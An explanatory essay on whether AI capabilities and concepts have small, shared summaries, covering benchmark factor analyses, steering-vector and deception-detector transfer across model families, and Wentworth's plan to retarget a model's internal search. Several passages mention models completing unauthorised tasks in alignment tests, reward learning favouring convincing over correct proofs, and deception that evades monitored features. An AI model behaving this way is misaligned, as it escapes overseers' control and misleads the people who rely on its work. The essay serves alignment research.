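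Within one family of models, a single number gives the loss, with no need to look at the weights. This is an impressive compression, but the constants differ between families, and the loss is the answer to only one query. Two models can have the same loss even if one is slightly better at predicting French and the other is slightly better at predicting arithmetic.

### How many abilities are there?

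Ruan and colleagues looked for a summary that would work across model families and answer more queries. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, which test abilities such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third mostly programming, and the three together accounted for about 97 percent.

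The components also followed a simple law. If $S_m$ is the short list of components for model $m$, and $C_m$ is the computation used to train it, then

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are constants for the model's family. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on multi-step tasks that were not among the eight benchmarks. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the summary answered a query that nobody had used to build it. The 97 percent is less impressive, since eight benchmarks can't have more than eight components.

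Later studies agree that one factor dominates but disagree on how many others there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used six factors for a collection of tests of text embedding models, although three gave a rough approximation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of only 29 models, whose three factors fit the data less well than social science usually requires, and another analysis that found two factors, one of them general.

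According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one main reason for the disagreement is that researchers test different populations of models. In people, for example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together between the ages of three and 18, so a single factor called "growth" would explain most of the variation in both, but among adults shoe size barely predicts vocabulary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that benchmarks look more closely related when they compare models released years apart, because such models differ on almost any task. A single scale cannot rank both people and models, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

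Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a larger set of benchmarks, and the first component captured only about half the variance. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise but interpretable. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

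The same article offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, although Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the second. The difference matters for the hypothesis because a deep general factor is a fact about the models and should predict how they do on new kinds of task. A contingent one mostly reflects what developers chose to work on, so it could fail to predict performance on any task they ignored.

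### Models with the same score

The Epoch Capabilities Index summarises each model with one number, based on 41 benchmarks. Every benchmark has its own S-shaped curve that turns the number back into an expected score. A standard curve of this kind is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(A_m-D_b)}}$$

where $A_m$ is the model's index, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k_b$ is the steepness of the curve. With a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an index of 160 should score 50 percent and a model with an index of 174 should score 80 percent.

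One number per model is enough only because the curves contain so much of the information. Each curve has two constants, so 41 benchmarks need 82, and a new benchmark needs its own curve, which researchers can get only by testing models on that benchmark. The average of $\log p$ was a perfect one-number summary of the two-group town for the same reason. The index is better than that trick because the same curves work for many models, just as the mean and standard deviation work for many towns. Benchmark scores have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, but the lowest is 0.46, even though the index is calculated from these same scores.

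In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, with Fable at a record 174, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Anyone who knew only the index would therefore expect them to do about equally well on any benchmark. But on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, so the setup mattered more than the choice between these two models.

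If we treat the scores as success rates and suppose that the summary predicts the midpoint for both models, the leakiness is only about 0.005 nats per task, less than the 0.014 nats for the question about adults taller than 190 centimetres. But GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall from a perfect score is 41 percent larger than Fable 5.2's, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs reliability. The tie is also only approximate, and if the curve for ARC-AGI-3 rises from 10 to 90 percent within about ten index points, a difference of one point could produce the whole gap.

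A steep curve can't explain a reversal, however, because every curve rises with the index, so the model with the higher index is predicted to score higher on every benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Unless this reversal is measurement error, describing the two models takes at least one more number.

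The leaks are larger for queries about conduct. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed similarly on another overall index. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes that index, found that they differed in hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The rate was 92 percent for Sol and 51 percent for Astra. A summary that predicted the midpoint for both models would leak about 0.1 nats per question, roughly 20 times as much as on ARC-AGI-3. The software company MindStudio reports an even larger difference in alignment tests, where Sol completed unauthorised tasks 48.2 percent of the time and Astra never did.

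### Average and worst-case behaviour

Most benchmark scores are averages. If $f(x)$ is the probability that a model fails on input $x$, and $p(x)$ is how often that input occurs in the test, a benchmark estimates the first of these quantities, while someone trying to make the model fail cares about the second:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x f(x)$$

Suppose a model always fails on one request, which makes up a millionth of all requests, and never fails on any other. Its average success rate is 99.9999 percent. Testers who picked requests at random would need to try about three million for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. But an attacker who knows the request can cause the failure every time. A second model might have almost the same average and no such request, and nobody could tell the two apart from a summary based on average scores.

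Average scores can be misleading even about ordinary work. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take a person several weeks, grades each task on a list of criteria. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. The average share of criteria met doesn't determine how many tasks a model completes perfectly. If each task has 20 criteria, a model that meets 84 percent of them on average would complete 3 percent of tasks perfectly if its failures were independent, but 84 percent if it failed every criterion on some tasks and none on the rest.

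Developers already treat these queries separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (reviewed in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) has one section on a capabilities index and another on resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The success of these small summaries is therefore evidence about a particular set of queries. Benchmarks are not a random sample even of the useful queries about average performance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. On tasks from Epoch AI's work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. Hong later found that neither of the two models that topped the index in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

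Principal component analysis has the same limit, because it finds the best summary of the scores in a table using only those scores. Low leakiness on the scores guarantees low leakiness on another query only if the answer to that query can be worked out from the scores. The GPT-4 prediction shows that a summary can sometimes succeed without this guarantee, but that query was still about average performance. Rare failures might also have a small summary, but researchers would have to look for it by deliberately provoking failures, since average scores contain almost no information about rare ones.

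## What would the hypothesis mean for interpretability and alignment?

Some researchers study a model's internal activity, a field called interpretability, because average scores reveal little about rare failures. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people should recognise many of the concepts inside a model, and a method that finds them in one model should work on others. Otherwise, researchers may have to work out each model's concepts from scratch, and some may have no human equivalent.

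### When have researchers explained a feature?

If a feature of a vision model responds to nearly every photograph of a tree in a test collection, researchers would probably label it "tree". But if the feature is responding to leafy textures, it will also respond to a hedge and miss a bare tree in winter.

Wentworth argues that researchers have explained a feature only when they can tie it to a structure in the world, and that this requires a mathematical description of such structures. A label in ordinary language isn't enough, because the feature may not match what people mean by the word. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he also argues that researchers have treated neurons, directions and pieces of weight matrices as a network's basic units of meaning, though these often respond to several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because people choose units that are easy to measure instead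 of discovering the natural ones.

Sparse autoencoders can also divide a concept into features arbitrarily. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that they sometimes split one direction into several features that respond in different contexts. Two such features responded to different uses of words like "the" and "this". One was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet they had similar effects on the model, so neither feature alone is the whole concept.

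In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that interpretability must connect a network's activity to real things, but argued that existing methods do this. Researchers know what goes into a network, so they can trace how it transforms its inputs and test a guess about what a feature means. If a supposed car detector depends on a wheel detector for the lower part of the picture and a window detector for the upper part, it probably does detect cars. They also noted that almost two years after announcing the project, Wentworth had run no major tests of his hypothesis, while ordinary interpretability research was already producing evidence about universality.

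Tracing inputs makes a label more credible, but it doesn't provide a standard for when the label is good enough. Natural latents could in principle provide one.

### How to test a feature

Wentworth and Lorell require a natural latent to satisfy mediation and redundancy. Suppose a feature seems to mean "this document is in French", and half the documents in a collection are French and half English. A test could go as follows:

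1. Choose the observables in advance. Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two well-separated paragraphs of the same document.
2. Record whether the feature is on or off for the document as a whole. Call this value $\Lambda$.
3. Test redundancy by training one classifier to predict $\Lambda$ from the first paragraph alone and another to predict it from the second. If each is right 98 percent of the time, about 0.14 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains.
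4. Test mediation by training one program to predict the second paragraph from $\Lambda$ alone, and another to predict it from $\Lambda$ and the first paragraph. The difference between their average losses estimates

$$I(X_1;X_2\,|\,\Lambda) = H(X_2\,|\,\Lambda) - H(X_2\,|\,X_1,\Lambda)$$

5. Repeat the test on documents from other sources, and with random directions in place of the feature.

Almost any single feature will fail the mediation test. Two paragraphs of a document share a subject, a style and the names of people, which might amount to 30 bits of information, and a feature that is only on or off can account for at most one bit. Mediation is therefore a sensible test for a large set of features taken together.

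A single feature can still pass the redundancy test, and the translation theorem then applies to it. If another model makes the same predictions about the paragraphs, any set of that model's features that mediates perfectly leaves at most 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the French feature. But any mediation error adds to this limit. If the set misses one of the 30 shared bits, the limit exceeds the French feature's entropy, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the set carries any information about that feature.

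Nobody seems to have published a test like this on the features of a large language model. The closest work is much simpler, such as Wentworth and Lorell's clustering of irises and Kirchner's use of condensation costs to compare descriptions of small language models. Sampling documents may also not be enough, because a feature could pass on every sample and still fail on an unusual input. Researchers may therefore need to analyse how the network computes the feature.

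Passing the test wouldn't show that the model uses the feature, either. Adragna points out that any data set seems to contain a massive number of natural latents. All the dogs in a collection have something in common, but the grey, three-legged ones have more. Just 20 dogs can form over a million groups, and the theory doesn't predict which of these a model will learn to distinguish.

### Do directions for traits carry over?

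For safety research, the most useful features to find in every model would be those for traits such as honesty and harmfulness. Researchers usually look for a trait's direction by averaging a model's activity $h$ over examples with the trait and subtracting the average over examples without it:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

They can then steer the model, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to its activity as it runs.

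*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compared the directions for ten traits and types of content in models from five families. To make the directions comparable across models, each was described by its similarity to the model's activity on the same 300 prompts. Corresponding directions had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, where 1 means identical, but only 0.19 between Gemma and these four.

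Kim and Han then tested whether directions from some models would work in another. For the four similar families, a classifier trained only on other models correctly identified which of the ten categories a prompt belonged to 83 percent of the time. For Gemma, it recognised 1 percent of the maths problems and none of the toxic comments. Kim and Han also averaged the refusal directions of several models, converted the average for a new model and steered the new model with it. This raised the new model's refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points.

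This is good evidence that some directions recur, but the design may exaggerate the similarity. For each model, Kim and Han chose the layer where the directions best matched those of other families. Their toxicity direction came from comparing toxic online comments with news articles, so it may partly distinguish comments from news. The refusal direction is less likely to have this problem, because the harmful and harmless requests came from the same collection.

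The evidence on honesty has a similar problem. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception detector trained on Qwen also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2. When the researchers controlled for text length, transfer between model families held up for only two of the three, and the result for Phi-3 was unresolved. Transfer between languages held up under the same control.

A direction can also change a model's behaviour without representing the intended trait. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes how Syed translated a misalignment direction between models from four families. The translated direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. This makes experiments without random controls hard to interpret. One such experiment, in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), swapped safety directions between Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights,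 without translating them. Both models became safer, and the smaller one did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. This may be because the models share a concept of safety, or because many different directions would have a similar effect.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why even a successful, well-controlled steering experiment doesn't identify a unique direction. If a model's later layers ignore some part of the model's activity, adding that part to a steering direction produces a different direction with the same effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) accordingly doesn't claim to have found a unique harmfulness direction, although its "evil" direction did influence behaviour.

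Directions can also vary within one model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines a universal direction as one that points the same way in every context and language. The direction for a chatbot's usual assistant persona is fairly close to universal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) steered a model away from this persona in tests in nine languages. The model gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often when steered with directions found in the language of the test than with the English direction.

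### Representing a value and acting on it

Even if every trait direction carried over perfectly, models' goals might differ from people's. The concepts of things people value, such as trees, health and other people, may well be natural abstractions. Wentworth first gave this a probability of about 70 percent, a figure that also covered the natural abstraction hypothesis, and later raised it to at least 85 percent.

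Wentworth is less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. Two people can share a clear concept of liberty but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. Such disagreements can be large between cultures, and he regards this as the main kind of argument against the claim.

Concepts such as love and humour may also depend on how human minds work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, makes a broader version of this objection in the comments on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thinks an AI could well share people's concept of an electron, but expects its concepts to differ more from theirs when they relate to action, and most when they refer to a mind's own workings. For example, "easy to understand" might mean nothing to a system that doesn't experience effort. He thinks human values depend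 heavily on concepts of this last kind.

A reader replied that any system that predicts people well needs a model of their values, including the ideals they fail to live up to. Similarly, knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. Some evidence suggests that language models have learned such structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used short moral scenarios to find directions for moral concerns, such as care, in 14 models. Steering along these directions also shifted the models' questionnaire answers about other values, such as benevolence and tradition. The answers shifted as predicted in 76 percent of 84 cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the models had learned from human writing about morality, and answering a questionnaire isn't the same as acting on a value.

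The same reader saw little reason to expect that a model would adopt the values it represents. A con artist also needs to understand what the victim cares about. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* also cites a study in which researchers could read the same information from different models, although that information had little influence on the models' predictions.

Developers could try to close this gap by rewarding good behaviour. Wentworth gives about a 10 percent chance that just rewarding models and fixing problems as they appear will be enough, even though he expects the models to have the right concepts. People who rate a model's answers make systematic mistakes. If they can't distinguish a correct proof from a convincing one, "convincing to the raters" predicts the reward better than "correct" does. A model that has both concepts may therefore learn to produce convincing proofs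 instead of correct ones.

### Redirecting a model's search

Wentworth's own plan is to set the model's goal directly. *The Plan − 2025 Update* restates it, starting with understanding agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably. Researchers would then look through a model's concepts for a good target and direct the model's search toward it, where "search" means a general internal process that takes a goal and finds ways to achieve it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values".

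The plan assumes that the model has a search process whose goal researchers can replace. Critics doubt this, because specialised shortcuts are usually faster than general search. A chess engine, for example, relies on rules for judging which positions are likely to win. If its new goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, most of these rules would be useless.

Wentworth replies that a general search can create its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide to any destination. He also points out that people can take on almost any task at work. But a person who agrees to solve a maths problem still has other goals, and critics doubt that a small edit could replace all of them with a new one.

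The target must also be accurate wherever the search might look. Let $U(x)$ be how good an outcome really is and $V(x)$ how good it is according to the model's version of the target. Suppose they never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $x_V$ is the best outcome by the model's version and $x_U$ is the truly best one, then

$$U(x_V) \ge V(x_V)-\epsilon \ge V(x_U)-\epsilon \ge U(x_U)-2\epsilon$$

Small errors therefore do little harm. But if $V$ is far too high for even a few outcomes, the search may choose one of them. Wentworth's example is a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A concept that matches the human one in ordinary cases may be good enough for labelling documents but still be a dangerous goal for a powerful system. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that a model's concepts of what people care about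 may exist but be very fuzzy.

Wentworth himself doubts that the plan is reliable enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The plan's first step is also far from complete, because researchers still don't know how networks represent natural abstractions.

### What if the concepts don't match?

Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right and advanced systems will use concepts very different from ours. In an extreme case, no faithful translation of a human concept would fit inside the system, so it could not represent what an instruction meant or reliably follow it. Interpretability researchers would find only rough correlations between the system's internals and human concepts, and these might break down in new situations.

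An AI system that learns from people seems unlikely to have concepts completely different from ours. As one reader pointed out, a system that couldn't understand human concepts at all couldn't use human science, and would have to rediscover it through slow experiments. A partial mismatch is more plausible. A system might understand everything in our textbooks and still do its most important planning with its own concepts.

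Greater computing power could widen the gap between an AI's concepts and ours. People treat a coin toss as random, but a system with good enough sensors and enough computing power might predict it from the coin's spin and the air currents. It would have little use for our summary, "50 percent heads". Extra computing power wouldn't help in the same way with a gas, where chaos quickly destroys the detail. People can learn some unfamiliar concepts, as chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero, but nobody knows whether they could learn all the important ones.

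### What can a developer rely on today?

A developer can use a trait direction from another model as a first guess, especially if the two models belong to families whose directions are known to be similar. The developer still has to test the direction on the new model, using labelled examples of similar length and random directions as a control. Kim and Han's results for Gemma show that a method that works in four families may not work in a fifth.

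Steering can reduce harmful behaviour without eliminating it. In the tests in nine languages, the unsteered model gave useful help with harmful requests 51 percent of the time, and steering it toward the assistant persona lowered this to 23 percent.

A model may still be harmful even if a detector finds no deception. The detector may have learned something correlated with deception rather than deception itself, or the model may deceive people without using the monitored features. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that no important part of the model's reasoning bypasses those features, and no current method can do this for a large model.

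Developers should also repeat these checks when they change how they train their models. Today's models may share concepts with people mainly because they learn from human text and images. A system that learned mostly from simulations or its own experience might still arrive at the same concepts, but the success of current methods is weak evidence that it would.
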